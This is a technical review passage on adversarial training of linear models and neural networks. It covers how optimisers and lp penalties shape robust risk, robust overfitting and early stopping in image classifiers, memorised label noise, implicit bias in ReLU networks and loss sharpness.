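Gradient descent can also reach sparse solutions if the linear model is parameterised differently. A diagonal linear network replaces each weight by a difference of squares, $\theta_j=u_j^2-v_j^2$, and trains u and v. It can represent the same functions as the original model, but the smallest value of $u_j^2+v_j^2$ that produces a given $\theta_j$ is $|\theta_j|$, reached by setting either $u_j$ or $v_j$ to zero. A small Euclidean length for the trained parameters (u, v) therefore means a small sum of absolute weights for the model, and a ridge penalty on u and v acts as an absolute-value penalty on θ.

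The training dynamics have the same bias. The gradient with respect to $u_j$ is $2u_j$ times the gradient with respect to $\theta_j$, so parameters that are already large change faster. If the weights start very small, a few useful ones can grow while the others stay close to zero.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a weaker result for this network than for steepest descent. If the adversarial loss tends to zero, the parameters converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest Euclidean length. They expect this point to be the global minimum but do not prove it.

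### How large the difference is

Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent, coordinate descent and gradient descent on a diagonal network in simulations with 512 features and between 64 and 1,024 training examples, under a per-coordinate attack. For each data set, they estimated the largest attack radius at which a perfect robust fit exists, then trained with smaller radii. Nearly all runs reached 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training set, so the methods differed only on test data.

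With a dense truth and dense inputs, all three methods had similar test accuracy when there was no attack. Under adversarial training with few examples, however, gradient descent's robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below that of the other methods, although the bounds had suggested little difference. With only four relevant features, coordinate descent and the diagonal network were already better than gradient descent without an attack, and the gap was wider at a quarter of the largest radius. Beyond some radius, the methods performed similarly again, in line with the theory. When the truth was dense and the inputs very sparse, coordinate descent did not beat gradient descent even under attack.

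The larger gap at small sample sizes could come from the shortage of data or from the stronger attacks that small training sets faced. Tsilivis and colleagues set the attack radius as a fraction of each data set's own limit, which tends to be higher when there are fewer examples to separate.

With a dense truth, dense inputs and half the largest radius, coordinate descent was more accurate than gradient descent under attack but less accurate on unaltered inputs. Coordinate descent is also slow for large models because it changes one weight at a time, and Tsilivis and colleagues had difficulty running it at large radii.

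They therefore compared gradient descent with sign descent on neural networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on a small subset of MNIST to tell 2s from 7s under a per-coordinate attack of radius 0.2. Both optimisers reached 100 per cent robust training accuracy, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test images, averaged over three runs. It also avoided the late rise in robust test error seen with gradient descent. The linear theory does not explain this success, because sign descent in a linear model favours dense weights, which suit this attack poorly.

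The ranking reversed with convolutional networks, where gradient descent had the higher robust accuracy. In both cases, the choice of optimiser mattered more under adversarial than ordinary training. For the convolutional networks, the difference grew as the radius increased or the training set shrank.

### The exact error for a chosen penalty

Bounds can rank penalties wrongly, as the simulations with dense true weights show. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) instead derive the exact limit of the robust risk for adversarial training with the penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|^r$. This is the ridge penalty when r = 2 and the absolute-value penalty when r = 1. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with independent features of variance 1, that the true weights are drawn independently at random, and that n and d grow with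 their ratio fixed.

For correct labels and a per-coordinate attack, two numbers determine the robust risk. One is the cosine ρ of the angle between θ and the truth. The other is $\kappa=\epsilon\|\theta\|_1/\|\theta\|_2$, the margin lost to the attack in standard deviations of the output. The risk is

$$R_\epsilon=\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}+2\int_0^{\kappa}\Phi\Big(\frac{\rho\,t}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\Big)\phi(t)\,dt ,$$

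where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The first term is the standard risk. The second is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until the attack moves them across its boundary. The penalty affects both terms, since it changes the angle as well as the spread of the weights.

Eight equations in eight unknowns determine ρ and κ after training. Four of the equations depend on the loss and the label noise, and the other four on the penalty and the attack norm. Vilucchio and colleagues solve them numerically and compare the results with simulations at d = 1,000. As in the theorem of Donhauser and colleagues, the per-coordinate radius has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d for the limit to be informative. The stated radius is therefore divided by √d, so a radius of 0.2 at d = 1,000 means a change of about 0.006 per feature.

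One of their figures plots robust risk against r for several attack radii, with n = d and λ tuned each time. Without an attack, r = 2 is best. As the radius grows, the best r moves smoothly from 2 to 1, so at intermediate radii a penalty between ridge and absolute value gives the lowest robust risk.

A simpler calculation reproduces this pattern. As before, a very strong penalty makes training maximise the average robust margin. If $a_j$ is the average of feature j times the label, the solution is

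$$|\theta_j|\propto\big(|a_j|-\epsilon\big)_+^{1/(r-1)} ,$$

with the sign of $a_j$. At r = 2 the exponent is 1, which is the closed form for ridge in the sparse setting. At r = 1.25 the exponent is 4, so the features most strongly related to the label receive nearly all the weight.

The table gives the resulting robust risks for n = d, correct labels and Gaussian true weights. These are large-sample values for a very strong penalty, whereas the published figure uses the best λ.

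| Radius, in units of 1/√d | r = 2 (%) | r = 1.5 (%) | r = 1.33 (%) | r = 1.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| 1 | 53.3 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 48.2 |

The best of these orders falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 as the radius grows, although every feature matters in this problem. At the largest radius, the attack is so strong that even the true vector is wrong on about 57 per cent of inputs. The best penalty at that radius does only slightly better than guessing.

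Vilucchio and colleagues also varied the amount of data and found that, with λ tuned, the absolute-value penalty beat ridge mainly when n/d was small and the radius large. When they compared r = 1, 2 and 3 at a radius of 0.2, only r = 1 had a boundary error that vanished as n/d went to zero.

With very little data, the ridge weights are close to independent Gaussian values, so κ is roughly 0.2 × √(2/π) = 0.16. The boundary error stays near 6 per cent however little data there is, while the standard risk approaches 50 per cent. At this extreme, the absolute-value penalty only avoids doing worse than guessing, so it has a practical advantage only when there are enough data to learn something.

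### When the adversary can change some features more easily

An attack may also change some features more easily than others. Vilucchio and colleagues consider attacks limited by $\sum_j s_j\delta_j^2\le\epsilon^2$, where feature $j$ is easier to change when $s_j$ is small. The dual norm of θ is then $\sqrt{\sum_j\theta_j^2/s_j}$, which suggests the penalty $\sum_j\theta_j^2/s_j$. This ridge penalty scales each $\theta_j^2$ in proportion to the square of how far the adversary can move feature $j$ alone.

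Their bound supports this choice. If the penalty is $\sum_jc_j\theta_j^2$, the attack's contribution depends on the largest value of $1/(s_jc_j)$, so a single feature that is easy to change but lightly penalised can dominate. Setting $c_j=1/s_j$ makes all these values equal. In their numerical comparison, the matched penalty gave the lowest robust risk, and its advantage grew with the radius.

In Scetbon and Dohmatob's example, where gradient descent failed, the adversary could change one feature by 10 and the other by 0.1. A penalty matched to these distances would be 10,000 times as strong on the first weight as on the second. The model could then learn the second weight while keeping the first near zero.

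### Many more features than examples

Xing and colleagues illustrate how unpenalised adversarial training for regression fails when d/n is very large. In a simulation with 20 examples, 1,000 features and ten non-zero true weights, the training loss approached zero at every radius they tried, while the robust test loss stayed well above zero.

They prove that an absolute-value penalty solves the problem when the true vector is sparse, the attack is Euclidean, and the features are independent with equal variance. In that case, the most robust linear model is the true vector scaled down, so it is also sparse. If relevant and irrelevant features are correlated, the most robust model may not be sparse, even when the true vector is.

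Let s be the number of relevant features, and let v² be the variance of the labels, including noise. The penalty strength λ must be at least a suitable multiple of $v\sqrt{s\ln d/n}$ but small compared with v. The gap between the robust risk and its lowest possible value then approaches zero, relative to v², as n and d grow.

The logarithm comes from chance correlations. In n examples, the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is typically about 1/√n, and the largest among d such features is about √(2 ln d/n). An absolute-value penalty above that level can hold all the irrelevant weights at exactly zero, whereas ridge only shrinks them. With s = 10 relevant features, s ln d is about 69 for d = 1,000 and 138 for d = 1,000,000. The number of examples therefore has to be well above these values, but it need not grow in proportion to d.

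The theorem also requires the radius to be below $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\|\theta^*\|_2/v$. Above this limit, the zero vector is the most robust linear model. Without noise, the limit is about 1.25, the same as in the early-stopping example with unlimited data.

Xing and colleagues show that unpenalised training also fails under a per-coordinate attack if the radius is of order 1/√d, but their recovery theorem does not cover that attack. The adversarial loss for this attack already includes the sum of absolute weights, but a separate penalty still affects training when that loss is close to zero.

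They also added the penalty to adversarial training of a wide residual network on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Under a per-coordinate attack of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 50.3 to 54.3 per cent and standard accuracy from 82.9 to 84.8. Under a Euclidean attack of radius 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 61.8 to 63.1 per cent. The larger gain under the per-coordinate attack fits the linear theory. But the comparison did not include an equally well-tuned ridge penalty, so the gains may come from regularisation in general.

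### Other optimisers

Less is known about robust margins under other optimisers. According to Feng and Paudice, Wang and co-workers proved in 2025 that methods other than gradient descent can maximise the robust margin faster, but the proof does not extend to per-coordinate attacks. Feng and Paudice also cite a 2026 analysis by Fan and co-workers of the margins favoured by Muon, an optimiser that treats weights as matrices, but that analysis covers only ordinary training.

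*Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that Adam's bias towards large margins depends on the learning-rate schedule, so knowing the optimiser is not enough to identify the penalty it implies. In nonlinear networks, a large margin may not make a model robust. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites settings in which gradient descent with infinitesimal steps can reach solutions whose robust margin is provably suboptimal.

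### When the structure of the truth is unknown

A practitioner who knows the attack can tell which norm of the weights makes a linear model fragile, but not whether a model with a small norm can predict well. Robust training accuracy is a poor guide to this, because methods that all reach 100% can differ by more than 20 percentage points on new inputs under attack. Accuracy on unaltered test inputs is also a poor guide, because it was nearly equal for the same methods.

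The practical way to choose a penalty is to fit models with ridge, absolute-value and intermediate penalties, each at several strengths, and compare their robust risk on held-out data at the radius of interest. Penalties at or near absolute-value deserve the most attention when the attack is per-coordinate, data are scarce and the radius is large. For linear models, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so the held-out examples give an unbiased estimate of each fitted model's robust risk. For neural networks, an attack that misses the worst perturbation underestimates the risk.

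With 200 held-out examples and an error rate near 42 per cent, each estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences will often be impossible to detect. In the table for n = d, the gap between the best two orders is below one percentage point at every radius except zero.

The absolute-value penalty performing best also doesn't show that only a few features matter. In that table, orders close to 1 perform best at the largest radius even though every true weight is non-zero. This is because the penalty reduces the damage from the attack, even though it recovers the true weights less accurately.

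## What happens in neural networks

During adversarial training, a deep network's robust test error usually reaches a minimum and then rises, even though the training loss keeps falling. Early stopping prevents most of this rise, as it does in linear models. A ridge penalty on the network's weights is much less effective, although in linear regression it is almost interchangeable with early stopping. Memorised label errors explain some of the network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. The theory of how training itself produces this vulnerability covers only very wide networks, very small ones and simple data.

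### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

In 2020, researchers usually trained networks for as long as possible, because longer training seldom increased test error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training is an exception. They trained convolutional networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet, and approximated the worst perturbation with the multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues.

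The main CIFAR-10 run lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate, which sets the step size, fell tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2 per cent shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end of the run. Standard test error, measured on unaltered images, fell slightly over the same period, so it gave no reason to stop training early.

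| Data set | Attack | Lowest robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Standard error at the robust minimum (%) | Final standard error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Per-coordinate | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | Euclidean | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Per-coordinate | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Per-coordinate | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
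| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | Per-coordinate | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

Perturbations could change each coordinate by at most 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training robust networks that others had released. The final errors fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

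The lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic, because Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set. Choosing the epoch with a separate validation set works almost as well. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images held out for validation, early stopping gave an 18-layer network a robust error of 46.9 per cent, compared with 46.7 per cent at its best epoch.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances standard against robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3 per cent by stopping the older method of Mądry and colleagues early, with the same type of network and the same attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1 to 50.6 per cent.

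Robust error reached its minimum just after a sudden drop in the learning rate, so they also tried smoother schedules. It still rose late in training, and its minimum was higher than with the sudden drop. A short run can avoid the rise. With a single-step attack, which needs less computation, 50 epochs gave a final robust error of 53.2 per cent, close to the best value of 53.7 per cent from a 200-epoch run. But using a short run amounts to choosing the stopping time in advance, and longer runs with the same kind of schedule still overfitted.

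### Penalties and extra data

The runs on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed robust overfitting despite a weight decay of 0.0005, so a small ridge penalty does not prevent it. Rice and colleagues tuned several stronger remedies for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, including cutout, which masks part of each training image, and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and their labels.

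| Method | Lowest robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| Absolute-value penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Ridge penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra images labelled by a classifier | 40.2 | 47.1 |

For early stopping, the final error is that of the network chosen on the validation set. Both penalties gave much higher final errors than early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalties strong enough to remove the late rise in error also prevented the network from fitting the data well. Combining a ridge penalty with early stopping lowered the best error by only 0.3 percentage points.

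The absolute-value penalty had the lower final error, but the ridge penalty had the lower minimum error, so the experiment does not settle which works better against a per-coordinate attack. The argument for the absolute-value penalty in linear models also does not carry over directly to deep networks, because the sum of absolute weights no longer gives the margin lost to the attack.

A ridge penalty may also fail to limit the sensitivity of a network that uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. Multiplying the weights before the normalisation by a constant leaves the network's output almost unchanged, so the penalty can shrink those weights without making the function smoother. Early stopping limits how far training changes the function, whatever the scale of the weights.

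Extra data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images and included them in adversarial training. The robust error then fluctuated by several percentage points late in training, so a good result still depended on choosing the right epoch. They attribute the gap between the lowest and final errors to these fluctuations, because they saw no severe overfitting.

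### Practice since 2020

Researchers still treat robust overfitting as an unsolved problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a central failure mode of adversarial training and reports that early stopping and weight averaging reduce it only partially. Weight averaging replaces the final weights with the average of the weights from many training steps. Larger, carefully designed networks typically achieve much higher robust accuracy than compact ones trained the same way, which has encouraged researchers to train a large robust network and then use its outputs to train a smaller one.

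Other remedies change the training objective. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists additional adversarial patterns, label smoothing and adversarial weight perturbation. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts both the weights and the inputs to raise the loss during training. *Does Order Matter* adds a learned form of smoothing and methods that identify which adversarial examples cause the overfitting and treat them differently.

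The linear theory suggests one reason label smoothing could help. Label smoothing replaces a certain label with one that is, say, 90 per cent certain. In a two-class problem, the logistic loss on an example is then smallest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, and increases beyond it. The weights no longer need to grow without limit to reduce the loss, so examples with small margins do not dominate training. A ridge penalty has the same effect in a linear model. Whether this explains the benefit in deep networks is untested.

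Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure, which occurs when training uses a single-step attack. Robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls from its peak to nearly zero. Rice and colleagues explain that the network has overfitted to the weak attack, so the failure is visible even on the training images under a stronger attack. Robust overfitting appears only on new images. A linear model cannot fail catastrophically in this way, because a single step gives the exact worst perturbation.

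A ridge penalty does not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting either. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), networks trained with the penalty still lost robustness late in training. Limiting the size of individual weights helped somewhat, but training remained unstable.

### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels are one cause of fragility. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that when inputs form tight clusters, even a few wrong labels can make every classifier that fits the training data vulnerable. Suppose the inputs fall into K equally common clusters, each with a single true class and a radius of ρ, and that each training label is wrong with probability f. If the number of training examples is at least

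$$\frac{K}{f}\ln\frac{K}{q},$$

then with probability at least 1 − q, an attack of radius 2ρ succeeds on every input.

The proof first shows that every cluster is likely to contain a mislabelled training example. A given cluster has none with probability at most $e^{-nf/K}$, which is q/K at the stated number of examples, so the probability that at least one of the K clusters has none is at most q. A classifier that fits the training data misclassifies each mislabelled example, and every other input in that example's cluster lies within 2ρ of it. For 100 clusters, 1 per cent wrong labels and q = 0.05, about 76,000 examples are enough.

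This is the classification counterpart of Peng and Yang's regression result, and it has a similar limitation. The attack must be able to reach a mislabelled training input. When the attack radius is small, this requires data clustered much more tightly than ordinary images are. Sanyal and colleagues note that real classifiers are far more vulnerable than memorised errors alone would make them.

They also found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their experiments, networks trained until they fitted noisy labels became more vulnerable as the share of wrong labels increased. Adversarially trained networks did not fit some of the mislabelled images, but they also failed to fit some unusual, correctly labelled ones. This second failure may explain part of their lower standard accuracy, since test sets contain similar images.

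Removing wrong labels did not make ordinary training robust. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that training also favours simple boundaries that pass too close to the data. They construct data that a straight line can separate perfectly. Every such line is vulnerable to attack on a small share of inputs, but a more complicated rule resists the same attack on all of them. On CIFAR-100, training with finer subclasses as labels increased robust accuracy, which they take as evidence that finer labels lead a network to learn more robust features.

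### Overfitting on cleaned digits

Donhauser and colleagues tested whether robust overfitting occurs in networks when the data contain almost no noise. They used MNIST images of the digits 1 and 3 and removed the difficult ones. To find these, they trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units on the full training data and discarded every image that at least one network took more than 100 epochs to fit.

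They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images and measured robust accuracy under a per-coordinate attack. Accuracy was significantly higher at the best epoch than at the end of training. They show the size of the gain only in a plot.

The result supports their claim that robust overfitting does not require wrong labels, but it does not directly test their theorem for adversarial logistic regression, because they describe the training as plain stochastic gradient descent, with perturbations only at test time. The noiseless linear regression result is closer to this experiment, since it also concerns models trained on unaltered inputs. The filter is also imperfect, because it removes images that are slow to fit, whether or not they are mislabelled, and keeps any mislabelled image that all three networks fitted quickly.

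### Very wide networks

A sufficiently wide network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which makes long training easier to analyse. According to Hou and colleagues, Fu and Wang showed that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes such networks less robust. Gao and colleagues had shown in 2019 that adversarial training can find the most robust parameters near the starting point if it runs for a suitable time. The two results are compatible because a network can become robust during training and lose that robustness later.

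In a parallel result for linear regression, Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training with a small radius yields the minimum-norm interpolator, which is no more robust than the solution ordinary training would give. Their theorem does not apply directly to wide networks, because the adversary changes a network's inputs rather than its features.

The analysis of wide networks thus supports early stopping in adversarial as well as ordinary training, but it assumes that the weights barely move. Rice and colleagues' image classifiers probably learn new features as they train, so the analysis may not explain their decline late in training.

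### When implicit bias selects a fragile network

The theory of implicit bias is less complete for networks that do learn features. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved a result that applies to two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly with a low enough logistic loss, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps brings the direction of the parameter vector towards that of a stationary point of an optimisation problem. The problem is to find the shortest parameter vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

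A parameter vector with a small norm does not guarantee robustness. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* reports that Frei and co-workers (*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*) and Melamed and co-workers found settings in which training approaches networks that are provably less robust than the best available.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs lie at 100 cluster centres of length 1, all at right angles to one another, with 50 centres in each class. Two networks both give every centre a margin of 1:

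- **One unit per class.** Each unit adds up the input's components along the 50 centres of its class, and the network outputs the difference between the two sums. An adversary can subtract 0.01 from each component of the correct class and add 0.01 to each of the others. This produces a tie, and the total change has a Euclidean length of only 0.1.
- **One unit per centre.** Each unit responds only when the component along its own centre exceeds 1/2. The adversary now needs a change of length 0.5.

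With the weights balanced between the two layers, the squared length of the parameter vector is about 28 for the first network and 447 for the second. A preference for short parameter vectors therefore favours the first network, which is five times easier to attack. The example does not prove where training ends, because a stationary point need not be the shortest vector.

A different activation function can reverse the preference. Suppose each unit cubes its positive output and divides the result by the squared length of its input weights, so that the output still grows in proportion to those weights. Using a single unit for all 50 centres of a class then adds about 707 to the squared length of the network's weights, while using 50 separate units adds 100. The network with separate units is also more robust, because the adversary needs a change of 0.71, which is half the distance between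 two centres and the most that any classifier could withstand.

Min and Vidal proved that when shallow networks with polynomial versions of the ReLU are trained on clustered data, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps reaches solutions with certified robustness. This means that no attack within a stated radius can change the prediction. Implicit bias can therefore help or harm robustness, depending on the activation function and the data.

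Even when the limit is robust, training may approach it slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* proves this for a network with two ReLU units and two training examples, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at zero, and for almost every starting point, the trained boundary's distance from zero falls only like 1/ln t with training time t. This is because the boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights, while its denominator grows like ln t.

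If that constant is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, the boundary is still about 0.05 from zero after a million steps. The paper describes the rate as prohibitively slow, but in this example the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input is already about 95 per cent of its maximum, so further training can increase it only slightly.

### Curvature of the training loss

The shape of the loss around the current weights also changes differently under adversarial training. Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction in weight space. With curvature s and step size η, a gradient step along that direction multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs, so the steps overshoot by growing amounts once s exceeds 2/η. In ordinary training, sharpness typically rises to about this threshold and then stays near it, a pattern known as the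 edge of stability.

Feng and Paudice found that under adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated with a long downward trend. They saw this pattern in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in a vision transformer, under both per-coordinate and Euclidean attacks. When they replaced the adversarial perturbations with small random ones, sharpness behaved much as in ordinary training. Changing the training inputs at every step is therefore not enough to cause the decline.

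They explain the decline with a model that has two weights, a and b. Without an attack, the loss near its minimum is $(ab)^2/2$. Setting a = 0 reaches the minimum even when b is large, and the sharpness is then b². Training ends at such a point, with sharpness near 2/η. An adversary who can shift a by up to ε changes the loss to $(|a|+\epsilon)^2b^2/2$, which is zero only if b = 0. The sharpness there is $(|a|+\epsilon)^2$, and training also brings a close to zero. For η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary threshold of 2/η is 200, while the adversarial limit is of order $\eta+\epsilon^2$, or 0.02 before constants.

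These measurements do not show whether lower sharpness improves robustness. Feng and Paudice trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, with smaller attacks than usual, and studied the training dynamics rather than robust test error. Their result can be consistent with earlier work that, according to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, links robust overfitting to sharp loss landscapes, because sharpness can fall during a run and still be high enough to affect robustness. Answering this question would require measuring sharpness and robust test error in the same run.

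### Linear predictions about width and attack type

The linear theory predicts that extra parameters do not remove robust overfitting, and Rice and colleagues found results consistent with this. They trained 28-layer networks of many widths on CIFAR-10. At every width, robust error was clearly higher at the end of training than at its minimum.

Wider networks were more robust overall. As width increased, robust error followed a double-descent curve, and robust error at the best epoch kept falling. In the linear example with one informative feature, by contrast, a higher d/n increased the unpenalised robust risk. The results can differ because adding a parameter to a linear model also adds an input feature that the adversary can change, while widening a network leaves the inputs unchanged.

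The prediction about attack type has weaker support. In linear classification, Donhauser and colleagues found almost no benefit from a penalty under a Euclidean attack. In the networks of Rice and colleagues, robust error rose under both Euclidean and per-coordinate attacks. The rise was smaller under the Euclidean attack on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but larger on ImageNet, at 32 percentage points compared with 23. The comparison is not well controlled, because the attack radii may not be equally hard to resist and the two CIFAR-10 runs used different networks.

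There is also reason to expect networks to differ from linear classifiers. A Euclidean attack of a given size reduces the margin equally for all linear classifiers with the same weight norm. But two networks with the same parameter norm can differ greatly in sensitivity, and each network's sensitivity also varies from input to input.

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture a mechanism for linear models in which the smallest robust margins rise while the weight spreads over more features. This mechanism is still untested in deep networks. Networks have no exact formula for the worst perturbation, but one could look for the same pattern by recording the margins of perturbed training examples throughout training. The gradient of the output with respect to the input could replace the linear weights, and the ratio of its ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm would measure how widely the sensitivity is spread. If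 the conjecture holds for deep networks, this ratio should rise with the robust test error.
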